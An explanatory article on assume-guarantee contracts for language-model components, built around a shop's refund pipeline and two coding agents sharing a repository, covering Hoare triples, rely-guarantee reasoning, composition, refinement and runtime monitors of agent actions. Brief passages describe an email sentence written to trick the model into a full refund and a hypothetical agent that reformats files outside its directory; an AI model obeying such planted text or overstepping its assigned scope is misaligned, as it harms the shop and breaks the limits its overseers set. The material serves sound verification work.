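# Assume-guarantee contracts for language-model agent components

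## What a contract between components is

An assume-guarantee contract consists of an assumption and a guarantee for one component of a system. The assumption is what the component may take for granted about its surroundings, and the guarantee is what it must do whenever the assumption holds. Engineers write such contracts so that they can check a system one component at a time, and so that separate teams or suppliers can build components without knowing each other's designs. The idea grew out of attempts to prove programs correct, spread to object-oriented programming in the 1980s, and later became a method for designing cars and aircraft. Researchers now apply it to software in which a large language model does part of the work.

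In this field, a component is any part of a system that receives inputs and produces outputs across a defined boundary. Its environment is everything outside that boundary that can affect it, including users, tools and other components.

### A refund system in two parts

Suppose a shop automates its refunds with two components. A language-model component reads a customer's email and produces a refund record, which holds an order number and an amount. A payment component, which is ordinary code, takes the record and sends that amount to the card that paid for the order. For example, when a customer writes that one item in an €80 order arrived broken, the language-model component produces the record "order 4417, €30" and the payment component sends €30. The shop wants to be sure that no customer gets back more than the order cost.

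To check this on the whole system, the shop would have to try every possible email against every possible state of its accounts. There are 10⁴⁰⁰ ways to fill a hundred-word email from a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Most are nonsense, but there are still far too many sensible ones to try. Each added component multiplies the number of possible states, so ten components with a thousand states each have up to 10³⁰ states between them. Computer scientists call this state-space explosion. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to specify and verify agents (language models that act through tools), found no study with a general method for verifying arbitrary arrangements of several agents part by part.

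A condition at the boundary lets the shop check each component separately. If the shop can establish that the refund in every record is no more than the order's remaining refundable amount, it can check the payment component against only such records, without considering the emails. There is good evidence that this works for ordinary code. *Agentic Model Checking* (2026) describes BMC-Agent, a tool that attaches a contract to each function of a program and checks the functions with a model checker, which searches exhaustively, up to a fixed bound, for a run that breaks a rule. The tool found bugs in real drivers that a checker working on the whole program at once could not reach. Language models guide BMC-Agent's search, but it still checks written code.

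Writing the conditions down also exposes what each team had assumed without stating. In *Contracts for System Design*, Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2018) cite an industry survey in which 63% of automotive integration, test and verification tasks ran late. They blame recurring failures between manufacturers and suppliers on incomplete descriptions of the conditions in which a part must work. In *Design by Contract*, Jézéquel and Meyer draw a similar lesson from the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket on 4 June 1996, which a software error ended about 40 seconds after takeoff, at a reported cost of half a billion dollars.

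### Preconditions, postconditions and blame

The oldest contracts apply to a single piece of program. *The Algebra of Contracts* (Incer Romeo, 2022) traces them to a 1949 note in which Alan Turing advised programmers to make definite assertions that a checker could go through one by one, and from which the correctness of the whole program would follow. *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (Hoare, 1969) supplied a logic for this kind of reasoning. Its basic statement is the Hoare triple, now written {P} C {Q}. It means that if P is true before the command C runs, and C finishes, then Q is true afterwards.

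For the payment component, let p be the price of the order, a the amount in the record, r the total refunded on the order so far, and r₀ the value of r before the run. The triple is then:

{r = r₀ and 0 < a ≤ p − r₀} pay {r = r₀ + a}

Any program that satisfies this triple keeps refunds within the price, because a is at most p − r₀, so r₀ + a is at most p. The proof does not depend on where a came from.

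Because of the words "and C finishes", a triple is true of any program that never finishes. Hoare's example program divides x by y through repeated subtraction, and his proof covers all non-negative whole numbers, including y = 0, for which the loop never ends. Similarly, a payment component that hangs on every record satisfies the triple above. If the shop also wants to guarantee that customers are paid, it has to prove separately that the component terminates.

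Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, turned the triple into a working practice for programmers and built it into the programming language Eiffel. Meyer's model is the commercial contract. A Paris courier agrees to deliver a package within four hours for 100 francs, provided the package weighs at most 5 kg and measures at most 2 metres in any dimension. A customer who hands over a 10 kg package has no claim on the courier. In software, the customer is the calling program and the courier is the routine it calls. P becomes the precondition and Q the postcondition. Meyer also uses class invariants, which are properties an object must have when a program creates it and after every call that other code may make on it.

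| Condition | For the payment component | Where the bug is if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | The order exists, and the amount is positive and no greater than what remains refundable | In the caller, which passed on a bad record |
| Postcondition | The refunded total has risen by exactly that amount, and the money has gone to the original card | In the payment component |
| Invariant | No order's refunded total exceeds its price | In the payment component, if the invariant and the precondition held when the call began |

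It follows from this division of blame that a routine should never test its own precondition, a rule many programmers find uncomfortable. Meyer argues that redundant checks add code, and more code means more can go wrong. Either the caller must ensure the condition or the routine must handle the bad case as part of its normal work. The shop could have the payment component accept any record and answer "rejected" when the amount is too large, but that would be a different contract, with a weaker precondition and more duties for the payment component. Meyer recommends whichever contract gives the simpler design. But trusting the caller assumes that its programmer can make it satisfy the condition, which is a much safer assumption about code than about a language model.

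Concurrency also causes problems for preconditions, as Meyer acknowledges. Suppose a customer sends two emails about order 4417 and the language-model component produces two records of €50. A program checks both records before any money has been paid out and finds each within the €80 limit. The payment component then pays both, for a total of €100. The precondition was true at each check but false by the time the second payment ran. To prevent this, the shop needs conditions on the order of events as well as on the state just before and after a call.

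### Contracts as sets of traces

The general form of a contract handles such cases by describing whole histories. A trace is the recorded sequence of events at a component's boundary; for the payment component, the events are records coming in and payments going out. Any condition on histories defines the set of traces that satisfy it. *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone, 2007) gave an early mathematical account along these lines, and the later literature largely shares its notation. A contract is a pair C = (A, G), where the assumption A and the guarantee G are sets of traces.

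For the payment component, A could contain every trace in which each arriving record names an existing order and specifies a positive amount no greater than what remains refundable after subtracting the amounts of earlier records that still await payment. A trace with the two €50 records now falls outside A. G could contain every trace in which each record is followed by exactly one payment of the right amount to the right card, and no other payment occurs.

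A component M also corresponds to a set of traces, all those it could produce under any input whatever. M meets the contract, or implements it, when every one of its traces lies in G or outside A:

M ⊆ G ∪ ¬A

Here ¬A is the set of all traces not in A. An environment E is valid for the contract when all of its traces lie in A (E ⊆ A). Incer Romeo defines implementation slightly differently, requiring that M, joined to any valid environment, produce only traces in G. The two definitions agree because joining M to E leaves only the traces that both allow, M ∩ E, and the largest valid environment is A itself. The requirement is therefore M ∩ A ⊆ G, which is equivalent to the formula above.

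Benveniste and colleagues call a contract consistent if some component implements it, which requires G ∪ ¬A to be non-empty, and compatible if some environment is valid for it, which requires A to be non-empty. If the shop assumes nothing and requires the payment component to send a report every evening but never send a message to anyone, no trace can satisfy both requirements, so the contract is inconsistent. If the shop assumes that at least one record arrives each day, that every record carries the customer's home address, and that no record carries personal data, no environment can satisfy all three assumptions, so the contract is incompatible.

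Consistency is a weak test, however. If A excludes even one trace, ¬A is nonempty, and the contract is consistent whatever its guarantee.

### When the assumption is false

The same feature of the definition affects contracts with sensible guarantees. Suppose the customer asks for €30 and the language-model component slips a zero into the record. The payment component's trace for the day has two events:

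record (order 4417, €300), payment (order 4417, €300)

The order cost €80, so the record breaks the assumption and the trace lies outside A. The trace therefore lies in G ∪ ¬A whatever G contains, and the payment component has met its contract. The guarantee is vacuous on this trace because its assumption is false, so the component would also have met the contract by paying €3,000 or by sending the money to a stranger.

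Kastenbaum, Boyer and Talpin (2021), in *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts*, checked this part of the theory with Coq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. They use single system states where this account uses traces, but the logic is the same. They proved that saturating a contract, which means replacing G with G ∪ ¬A, changes neither its implementations nor its valid environments. Every contract therefore already permits its component to do anything once the assumption fails, even if its author didn't write that down.

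Showing that the shop's money is protected requires showing both that the payment component meets its contract and that its actual surroundings, including the language-model component, form a valid environment. The limit on the amount is an assumption in the payment component's contract, so it must be a guarantee in the contract of the component that writes the record. There are exact rules for combining the two contracts into one for the whole system. When something goes wrong, it also helps to know whether an assumption or a guarantee failed. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) expresses agent contracts in temporal logic and gives the two failures different verdicts, though its monitor blocks the action in either case.

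### What changes when a component contains a language model

A language-model component is one whose output comes at least partly from a call to a language model. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026), a study of where such calls occur in programs, fits them into Hoare's scheme. The program inserts its current state x into a prompt template π, the model M returns an answer, and the command in the middle of the triple is M(π(x)). Developers can place conditions on the situation before the call, on the request itself, or on the answer. Conditions on the request have no real counterpart in Hoare's logic, where the command is already a complete set of instructions.

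Hoare started from the premise that all the properties of a program can, in principle, be deduced from its text. The closest thing the refund component has to such a text is a prompt, such as "find the order number and the amount due", but the prompt does not determine the output. The output depends mainly on a very large collection of learned numbers. Nobody wrote these numbers individually, and a reader will not find a rule among them that limits refunds to the price of the order.

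The output also varies, because a language model normally draws each piece of its answer at random from a probability distribution. The same email may give €30 on one run and €300 on the next. The input is open-ended text, which is harder to check than the payment component's two fields. A few lines of code can reject a record with a missing order number, but an email may contain two complaints, sarcasm, or a sentence the sender wrote to trick the model into a full refund.

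Leoveanu-Condrei (2025), in *A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design*, accepts the randomness and treats language models as probabilistic black boxes that satisfy a contract only with some probability. This departs from the definition over traces, M ⊆ G ∪ ¬A, which covers every trace that M can produce, however rare. A model that samples from its full distribution gives at least a tiny probability to every record it could write, including records for €3 million and for orders that do not exist. On its own, such a component therefore fails almost any useful guarantee. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* accordingly lists adapting assume-guarantee contracts to agents with non-deterministic outputs as an open problem.

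Developers discharge a guarantee by giving sufficient grounds that it holds. For a language-model component, they can attempt this in three ways. They can enforce the guarantee with code around the model that stops or corrects any output that would break it. They can run the component many times and measure how often the guarantee holds. Or they can prove from the model's learned parameters that no input allowed by the assumption leads to a forbidden output.

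## How contracts combine into a guarantee for the whole system

No matter how developers show that each component meets its guarantee, they still need rules for combining the contracts into one statement about the whole system. Checking each component separately is not enough, because each is part of the others' environment. The rules depend on how the components affect each other and are hardest to state for components that share data.

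### Interference

Programs interfere when one changes data that another is using. Suppose the shop runs two copies of its payment component, which handle a €10 refund and a €20 refund on the same order at the same moment. Each adds its amount to the refunded total r, which starts at 0. On its own, the copy handling the €10 refund satisfies the triple {r = 0} add 10 {r = 10}. But if the other copy runs first, r is 20 when this one starts, and the triple does not cover that case.

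Susan Owicki and David Gries published a method for such programs in the mid-1970s. The prover writes an ordinary proof for each program, with an assertion before and after every statement, and then checks that no statement in one program can falsify an assertion in the proof of the other. In the refund case, the assertions for the copy with the €10 refund can be that r is 0 or 20 before its addition and 10 or 30 after it. For the copy with the €20 refund, they can be that r is 0 or 10 before and 20 or 30 after. When both copies have finished, both final assertions hold, so r is 30.

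This works only if each addition is indivisible. If the copies read r, compute the sum and write it back in separate steps, both can read 0. The total then ends at 10 or 20 although the shop has paid out €30, and the next check against the order's price uses the wrong figure.

The method also needs the finished text of every program. In *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs* (1983), Jones called this unacceptable for developing software, because a team could build on a mistaken assumption for months and discover it only in the final check. The number of checks also grows quickly. Ten programs of a hundred statements each need about 900,000 checks, because each statement can affect about a hundred assertions in each of the nine other programs' proofs.

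### Rely and guarantee conditions

Jones's remedy was to write down the permitted interference before anyone writes the code. Each program gets a rely-condition, which limits the changes other programs may make to the shared data while it runs, and a guarantee-condition, which limits the changes it may make itself. Both are relations between the state before a change and the state after it. For example, x′ = x means x does not change, and t′ ≤ t means t never increases.

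In one of Jones's examples, several tasks search different parts of an array for the lowest position at which some property holds. They share a variable t, which stores the lowest such position found so far. Each task relies on its part of the array staying the same and on t never rising. It guarantees that it will change t only by lowering it to a position where the property holds. The tasks can run together because each task's guarantee implies what the others rely on.

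These conditions are a special case of contracts over traces. *Reasoning about concurrent loops and recursion with rely-guarantee rules* (Hayes, Meinicke and Jones, 2025) labels every step in a trace as belonging to the program or to its environment. The assumption then contains the traces in which every environment step satisfies the rely-condition, and the guarantee contains those in which every program step satisfies the guarantee-condition. The ten programs now need about 2,000 checks of statements and assertions, each against the conditions of the program it belongs to, plus 90 comparisons of one program's guarantee-condition with another's rely-condition.

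Vafeiadis and Parkinson (2007), in *A marriage of rely/guarantee and separation logic*, give the rule for running two programs in parallel. Let R be the set of steps that the outside world may take, and G₁ and G₂ the sets of steps that the two programs may take:

- Program 1, relying on R ∪ G₂, guarantees G₁.
- Program 2, relying on R ∪ G₁, guarantees G₂.
- Therefore the pair, relying on R, guarantees G₁ ∪ G₂.

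Program 1 must tolerate R ∪ G₂ because any step it does not take itself comes from outside or from program 2. Every step the pair takes is a step by one of its members, so the pair's guarantee is the union of the members' guarantees.

### Two agents in one repository

Suppose two coding agents work in the shop's software repository. Agent 1 owns the files in the billing directory, F₁, and agent 2 owns the files in the emails directory, F₂. No file is in both. Human developers also change the repository but have agreed to leave these two directories alone. Writing s(f) and s′(f) for the contents of a file f before and after a step, the conditions are:

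| Steps by | Condition |
|---|---|
| The developers (R) | s′(f) = s(f) for every f in F₁ or F₂ |
| Agent 1 (G₁) | s′(f) = s(f) for every f outside F₁ |
| Agent 2 (G₂) | s′(f) = s(f) for every f outside F₂ |

Agent 1 has to tolerate every step in R ∪ G₂. The developers have agreed not to change files in F₁, and agent 2 changes only files in F₂, which does not overlap F₁. Agent 1 can therefore rely on its files not being changed by anyone else, and the same argument works for agent 2. By the parallel rule, every step of the pair changes files in only one of the two directories, so a day's work by both agents changes nothing outside them.

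Any fact that agent 1 uses must also be stable, meaning that no step in R ∪ G₂ can make it false. "The billing files contain no syntax errors" is stable because it depends only on F₁. "The billing tests pass" may not be stable, because if one of those tests calls a function in the emails directory, agent 2 can break the test without touching agent 1's files. The agents then need another clause, for instance that agent 2 will not change what that function accepts and returns.

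Some files, such as a changelog to which both agents add lines, can't belong to a single agent. Each agent could promise to add lines and never delete any, which would make "my line is in the changelog" a stable fact. But an agent that reads the file, adds its line and saves the result will delete any line the other agent saved in the meantime. Hayes and colleagues treat a similar case, in which a program removes an element from a set while other programs may be doing the same. Their program uses an instruction called compare-and-swap, which writes the new value only if the old one has not changed since the program read it. If it has changed, the program tries again.

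In the set example, the retries must end, because an attempt can fail only if another program has removed something, and a finite set can shrink only so many times. A changelog can keep growing, so an agent could in principle retry forever while the other keeps adding lines. The promise that protects the file's contents is therefore not enough to ensure that both agents finish.

Vafeiadis and Parkinson point out a practical drawback of rely-guarantee reasoning. The prover has to check every state update against the rely and guarantee conditions, even when the update obviously cannot interfere with anything. In their example, a program splits an array in two and sorts both parts at once, and the programmer has to state that each half of the program leaves the other part of the array alone. Their combined logic divides the state into private parts, where no interference is possible, and a shared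 part with rely and guarantee conditions. For the coding agents, this would correspond to giving each one its own copy of the repository and writing conditions only for when they merge their changes.

### Assumptions that go in a circle

In the repository, agent 1's guarantee supports agent 2's assumption, and agent 2's guarantee supports agent 1's assumption. This looks like circular reasoning, and the same pattern arises when components only exchange messages. Abadi and Lamport (1994), in *Open Systems in TLA*, credit a 1981 method by Jayadev Misra and K. Mani Chandy as the first they know of to handle such circular reasoning soundly. The method covered properties of the kind "nothing bad ever happens". Misra, Chandy and Smith (1982), in *Proving safety and liveness of communicating processes with examples*, proved these properties by induction on the number of messages sent.

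Abadi and Lamport (1995) use a small example in *Conjoining Specifications* to show when circularity is harmless. One process repeatedly sets its output c to the current value of d, and the other repeatedly sets its output d to the current value of c. Both outputs start at 0.

Suppose two processes each have a contract that guarantees their output will always be 0, provided the other's output is always 0. Both processes satisfy this contract, and both outputs stay at 0. Now suppose each contract instead guarantees that the process's output will eventually be 1, provided the other's output is eventually 1. The same two processes also satisfy this contract, but neither output ever becomes 1.

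The difference lies in how each promise can be broken. If either output ever stops being 0, there is a first moment when it does, and the process responsible has broken its promise while the other was still keeping its own. Properties that can be broken only at a definite moment are called safety properties. A promise to output 1 eventually cannot be broken at any particular moment, because the process might still output 1 later. Properties that require something to happen eventually are called liveness properties.

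Abadi and Lamport make the argument exact with a stricter form of contract, in which, for every n, if the assumption holds for the first n states of a trace, the guarantee must hold for the first n + 1. Both assumptions hold trivially for the first zero states, so both guarantees hold for the first state. Each guarantee is the other component's assumption, so both guarantees then hold for the first two states, and so on. This induction can't prove "eventually 1", because any finite run of zeros could still be followed by a 1.

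The plain contract over traces, M ⊆ G ∪ ¬A, excuses more traces than the stricter form, but Abadi and Lamport conclude that both allow the same implementations. For example, the plain contract excuses a trace in which a payment component sends €3,000 to a stranger in the morning and an invalid record arrives in the afternoon. But unless the component can predict the afternoon, M also contains a trace with the same morning and only valid records, and that trace breaks the contract. Abadi and Lamport prefer the stricter form because it gives simpler rules for composition.

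Their general rule also covers assumptions about the outside world. Suppose a shop has one agent that answers customers and another that looks up orders, and each promises never to send a card number to anyone as long as it has never received one. To combine the two contracts, the shop has to show that what each agent assumes follows from the two guarantees and the shop's own assumption that customers never send card numbers. It may use only the safety part of the guarantees. That part is enough here, so the pair will never send a card number as long as no customer does.

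### Two agents that wait for each other

Suppose a coding agent promises to submit a patch eventually, provided the reviewing agent eventually sends its requirements. The reviewing agent promises to send its requirements eventually, provided the coding agent eventually submits a patch. If each waits for the other forever, neither sends anything, yet both have kept their contracts. A monitor (a program that reads the trace to detect broken clauses) cannot flag the problem, because after any finite wait a message may still arrive. Jones said the original rely-guarantee method did not yet handle deadlock.

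One solution is to make a promise unconditional. If the reviewing agent must send its requirements whatever happens, the coding agent's assumption holds, so it must deliver the patch. For longer chains, Misra and colleagues used techniques similar to those for proving that a program terminates, which involve finding a quantity that falls with every step and cannot fall forever.

A deadline can also help, because it turns a liveness property into a safety property. Suppose each agent must send its message by noon, provided the other has not missed the same deadline. Just before noon, neither has missed it, so under the stricter form of contract both must send their messages by noon. An agent that only waits would now break its own contract. No deadline will work, however, unless at least one agent can start without the other's message.

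### The composition formulas

Benveniste and colleagues' contracts over traces have one composition formula for all kinds of components. It requires guarantees in full, or saturated, form (G ∪ ¬A). For contracts (A₁, G₁) and (A₂, G₂) in this form, Benveniste and colleagues define the contract of the pair as:

G = G₁ ∩ G₂

A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂)

The pair must keep both guarantees. Each component already supplies part of what the other assumes, so their environment does not have to satisfy both assumptions in full. The second half of the formula for A therefore adds every trace on which either guarantee fails. Components that meet their contracts never produce such traces, so the environment does not have to rule them out.

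For the refund system, let e be the set of traces in which every email names an existing order. Let ℓ be the set in which every record names an existing order and stays within what remains refundable, and p the set in which the payments match the records exactly. Suppose the language-model component assumes e and guarantees ℓ. The payment component assumes ℓ and guarantees p. In full form, the guarantees are ℓ ∪ ¬e and p ∪ ¬ℓ, and the formulas give:

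G = (ℓ ∪ ¬e) ∩ (p ∪ ¬ℓ)

A = (e ∩ ℓ) ∪ (e ∩ ¬ℓ) ∪ (ℓ ∩ ¬p) = e ∪ (ℓ ∩ ¬p)

The customers no longer have to ensure that the records stay within the limit. The assumption of the pair is e, apart from traces on which the payment component has broken its contract (ℓ ∩ ¬p). On every trace in e, G requires both ℓ and p, so the payments match the records, the records stay within the limit, and no customer gets back more than the order cost.

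| Emails name orders (e) | Records within limit (ℓ) | Payments match (p) | In G | In A | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The system works as intended |
| Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | The payment component broke its contract |
| Yes | No | Either | No | Yes | The language-model component broke its contract |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | The records are valid although nothing required it |
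| No | Yes | No | No | Yes | The payment component broke its contract |
| No | No | Either | Yes | No | Neither component has broken its contract |

The formulas give a wrong answer if they use the short guarantees ℓ and p instead of the full form. A would then include every trace with a bad record, even one caused by an email that names no order. The pair's contract would require valid records on that trace, although the language-model component's contract does not. Two components that both meet their contracts could therefore fail the contract computed for the pair.

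The formulas also give only weak guarantees when contracts depend on each other in a circle. For the two processes that copy each other, they yield the true guarantee that either both outputs eventually become 1 or neither does. For "always 0", they likewise yield only that both outputs stay at 0 or neither does, because intersecting sets of whole traces ignores which violation came first. Proving that both outputs stay at 0 still requires the step-by-step argument.

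When one component has two contracts, perhaps written by different teams, they combine by a different formula. The guarantees again intersect, but the assumption is A₁ ∪ A₂, since the component must work in any environment that is valid for either contract. Benveniste and colleagues illustrate this with a control unit and a unit that monitors it. One contract requires the correct output if the control unit is healthy, and the other forbids a dangerous output if the monitoring unit is healthy. The combined contract assumes only that at least one unit is healthy. If one unit fails, the system must still meet the guarantee that depends on the other.

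### Replacing one component

A contract C′ = (A′, G′) refines a contract C = (A, G) if it assumes no more and guarantees no less. With guarantees in full form, this means:

A ⊆ A′ and G′ ⊆ G

Suppose a new component M meets C′. Then M ⊆ G′ ⊆ G, so M also meets the old contract C. Any environment E that was valid for C satisfies E ⊆ A ⊆ A′, so it is also valid for C′. The new component can therefore replace the old one without anyone rechecking the other components. Kastenbaum and colleagues proved the converse in Coq. If every component that meets C′ also meets C, and every environment valid for C is valid for C′, then C′ refines C.

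Refining one component's contract also refines the contract of the whole system. If C₁′ refines C₁, the pair's guarantee can only shrink, from G₁ ∩ G₂ to G₁′ ∩ G₂, and its assumption can only grow, because both halves of the assumption's formula grow. The pair's new contract therefore refines the old one, and any larger system that contains the pair is still correct.

The alternative payment component accepts every record and answers "rejected" to invalid ones. Its contract refines the original because the component assumes less and handles valid records the same way. A more accurate language model that works only on emails in English would have a contract that assumes more than the old model's, even if its records were always right. If the shop wanted to use it, the shop would have to check again where its emails come from.

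Changing the shared data can require a new check even when each component looks like a refinement. A later version of Jones's search example replaces the variable t, which two tasks share, with one variable for even positions and one for odd positions. Each task now has its own variable and relies on the other task never to change it. This condition was impossible to state when there was only one variable, so Jones had to prove again that the tasks can run together.

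Specialists disagree about how much effort contracts save in practice. Abadi and Lamport admitted in 1994 that they had applied their composition theorem only to toy examples. They also observed that a component built for one particular system rarely needs a general contract, because its designers can describe the components it will interact with instead. Lamport later criticised compositional proofs in *Composition: A Way to Make Proofs Harder*.

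In *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, Dardik and Kang (2025) split a protocol into components, gave each a contract, and searched for an invariant for each one separately. The invariants then combine into a proof for the whole protocol. They verified an industrial protocol used at the database company MongoDB that no existing automatic method of this kind could verify, although their own proof needed some human help. Contracts are most likely to be worth the effort when the system is too large to check at once or when its components change often, as they would for a company that switches to a new language model every few months.

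### Goals that agents can meet to a degree

In all the contracts so far, a trace either satisfies the guarantee or breaks it. *Contract-based Design and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems with Quantitative Temporal Requirements* (Dewes and Dimitrova, 2024) extends contracts to goals scored between 0 and 1. In its example, two trucks carry goods to a construction site and a faster vehicle provides a video feed. After each call, the video vehicle and at least one truck must be at the site within two time steps. This shared goal counts for half the total score, and each vehicle's own goal counts for a sixth. A truck that ever travels in bad weather gets half marks for its own goal, and one that stops returning to base for long enough gets none.

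If the weather is always bad and calls never stop, the best possible total is 5/6. The trucks can reach it if both travel in bad weather, or if one gives up its goal entirely so that the other can keep a perfect score. The contract lists which of these divisions the designers allow, and pairs each attainable total with an ordinary assume-guarantee contract that coordinates the trucks. The assumptions and guarantees in these contracts must be safety properties, as in Abadi and Lamport's circular arguments.

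The system satisfies its specification if, for every possible sequence of calls and weather, it scores as high as any system could have on that sequence. A component that usually scores high but occasionally scores far below what was possible would therefore fail. Dewes and Dimitrova model the vehicles as finite-state machines, which always respond to the same inputs in the same way.

### When a component meets its contract only usually

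The proof that composition works is short. If M₁ and M₂ meet their contracts in full form, then M₁ ⊆ G₁ and M₂ ⊆ G₂, so M₁ ∩ M₂ ⊆ G₁ ∩ G₂, which is the guarantee of the pair. This proof uses only the fact that each component meets its contract, so it holds whether a programmer wrote the component or a training process produced it, and whether or not the component behaves randomly. The proof for refinement likewise uses only M ⊆ G′. If a language-model component meets its contract, all of these rules apply unchanged.

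If the language-model component writes a record above the limit on one day in a thousand, however, M₁ contains a trace outside G₁, and the first line of the proof is false. The argument still works for each trace separately, so the system satisfies its guarantee on any day when both components satisfy theirs. These rules do not give the probability of such a day. They also do not limit the damage on a day when a record exceeds the limit, because the payment component's guarantee is then vacuous.

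Circular arguments are more fragile because each step depends on all the earlier ones. If one of the two agents that handle customer data sends the other a single card number, the receiving agent's assumption is false for the rest of the trace. The receiving agent may then send card numbers without breaking its contract. If it sends one back, the first agent is also released from its guarantee, and neither contract then requires the agents to stop sending card numbers.

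A single exception can also undo the stable facts that rely-guarantee reasoning depends on. If agent 2 keeps to its own directory for a month and then runs a formatting tool over the whole repository, agent 1's files may change after agent 1 has finished testing them. Agent 1's contract doesn't require it to test them again, because it could assume that nobody else would change them.

Refinement does not carry over directly to components that only usually meet their contracts. Suppose the old language model gets one record in a thousand wrong by leaving out the order number, and the new model gets one in two thousand wrong by adding a zero to the amount. The payment software refuses records without an order number, so the old errors cost the shop nothing. The new model makes half as many errors, but a €3 refund can now become €30 and still be within the price of the order.

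## What a language-model component could assume and promise

To rule out an error like the added zero, the shop needs a clause about what the customer is owed, and that clause is much harder to check than a limit on the amount.

Clauses for language-model components differ mainly in who or what can decide whether they held. A program can decide some of them in every case. For others, people agree on the answer but no program finds it reliably, so the shop's employees have to check a sample and estimate how often the clause holds. Some clauses call for judgement, and two careful people may disagree about the same email. For a few, nobody knows how to settle the question.

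The examples below use the refund reader, the language-model component that turns emails into refund records. Suppose it now has three tools, which let it look up an order, submit a refund record to the payment component, or hand the email to an employee.

### Promises that code can check

The easiest promise for a component to make is about the form of its output. The refund reader could guarantee that every record has exactly two fields, an order number and a positive amount in euros and cents. Developers write such a promise as a schema, which lists the fields and the type of value each may hold, and an ordinary program can check each record against it exactly. The check doesn't detect a wrong amount, so a record for €300 passes even if the correct refund is €30.

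Developers sometimes check only part of what they ask a model for. STORM, an open-source research agent, asks a model whether a user's topic is appropriate and tells it to answer exactly "Yes." or "No." *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* found that STORM's code tests only whether the reply begins with "No". The code therefore approves the topic if the model refuses to answer or replies "no" in lower case.

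A membership clause requires a value to come from a known list. The refund reader could promise to call only its three tools and to name only orders that exist. Models sometimes name tools they were not offered, and programs do not always detect this. In 28 of the 40 agent systems in the same study, the code did not fully check that a model's proposed action was one of those offered. Goose, a general-purpose agent, accepted the names of tools it had not offered to the model.

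The study distinguishes three strengths of enforcement. A clause is prompt-only if the program just instructs the model to comply, code-checked if a program tests the result, and capability-bound if the component lacks the means to break it. For example, a refund reader without a tool for deleting orders cannot delete one, even if an email causes the model to try. Developers often use weaker enforcement than they could. In 27 of the systems, they left a total of 268 clauses to the prompt that code could have checked. TradingAgents, which imitates a team of market analysts, instructs the model to choose at most eight indicators and use their exact names, but its code checks only that the reply contains a tool call.

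Clauses about the order and number of actions concern the whole trace. *Soteria* (2026), which describes a system for verifying agents' plans and enforcing rules on their actions, gives the example of an agent that may cancel a reservation only after looking up the same reservation. The equivalent for refunds is:

for every submit(x, a) in the trace, there is an earlier lookup(y) with y = x

Here x and y are order numbers and a is an amount. Without the condition y = x, the reader could look up order 4417 and submit a refund for order 4471. A program can check this clause by keeping a list of the orders looked up so far. A similar clause would allow at most one record per email. Checking each call in isolation is not enough for either clause. Xiao and colleagues constructed traces that violated such clauses even though each call was acceptable on its own.

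Code can also check limits on money and time. A program can compare the amount with what remains refundable before it passes the record on, and it can time the reader. The reader could also promise to stay within a fixed number of tokens, the pieces of words that providers count when they bill for a model's work.

### Promises about content

A faithful record agrees with the email it came from. A program can check that the order number in the record occurs in the email, but this check can accept a wrong record or reject a correct one. If a customer writes, "Order 4417 was fine, but the lamp in 4471 arrived broken," the check would accept either number. If the customer writes only "my order from last Tuesday" and the reader finds the number with its look-up tool, the check would reject the correct record. Employees who read these emails would nearly always agree on the right order, so the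 shop can have them label a thousand emails and measure how often the reader records the right one.

Clauses about meaning and intent are harder because people may disagree about the right answer. The reader could promise that each amount is what the customer is due under the shop's refund policy. But if a lamp works and sometimes flickers, one employee might refund the full price and another a third of it. A customer who writes "keep your money, I just want a lamp that works" probably wants a replacement, but may now be angry enough to accept only a refund. The shop can still measure how often the reader agrees with an employee, but the result will depend on which employee. Developers tend to leave such clauses to the model. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* found that 28% of the constraints on meaning were prompt-only, compared with 13% of those on form.

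### What the refund reader could take for granted

Assumptions are about the environment, so the refund reader cannot make them true itself. If another company hosts the model, the model's version and sampling settings are part of that environment. The shop's tests apply to one version, and replacing the model can change the reader's behaviour even if its code stays the same. A program can fix the settings, and most of the 40 systems fix at least some. STORM, for example, sets the temperature, the main control on randomness, to 0 by default. A program can also compare the version label in each reply with the label of the version the shop tested, but only the provider knows whether anything has changed under the same label.

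The shop might also want to assume that the customer wrote the email and that nothing in it is an instruction to the model. A login can establish who sent the email, but an honest customer may paste in text from elsewhere. Recognising instructions takes judgement, because a complaint normally contains a request. "Please refund the whole order" is a legitimate request, but "The refund limit no longer applies to this order" may be a trick or a customer's sincere misreading of a newsletter. Many programs mark outside text in the prompt; DeerFlow, another research agent, wraps messages in tags. The tags show which words came from outside, but they don't guarantee that the model will ignore instructions in them.

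Assumptions about length and language are simpler to check. A program can count words exactly and usually identify the language, although it may misjudge a very short email or one that mixes two languages.

The reader also has to assume that its tools return correct data. If the look-up tool reports a price of €800 for an €80 order, the reader could approve a refund of ten times what the order cost without exceeding the reported price. *Soteria* attaches a contract to each tool, with a precondition on its inputs and a postcondition on its inputs and outputs. For the look-up tool, the postcondition could require that the result has the same order number as the request and the refunded total is no greater than the price. Code can check both conditions, but to check that the price itself is right, the shop has to compare its database with another record, such as the card company's.

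Test results support a promise only if the emails that arrive resemble the emails in the tests. A shop that tested its reader in spring may receive very different complaints in December or after a product recall. Programs can compare the two sets of emails by length, vocabulary or topic, but no known measure of similarity guarantees the same error rate.

In a larger system, the reader might depend on other agents keeping their contracts. If an agent translates Italian emails and drops a "not", the reader receives a fluent English text with the opposite meaning. The reader cannot detect the error from the English text alone, so whoever checks that the translating agent meets its guarantee has to supply the grounds for the assumption.

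### A format for behaviour

*Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes a contract format that builds on Meyer's preconditions and invariants. Preconditions must hold in the starting state, invariants in every state, and governance constraints for every action. Invariants and governance constraints can each be hard or soft. An agent that breaks a hard clause, such as a ban on revealing personal data, breaches the contract at once. It may break a soft clause, such as a rule about tone, if it complies again within a set number of steps. The recovery part of the contract lists corrective actions for broken soft clauses. Bhardwaj also defines a version of the contract that needs to hold only with a stated probability.

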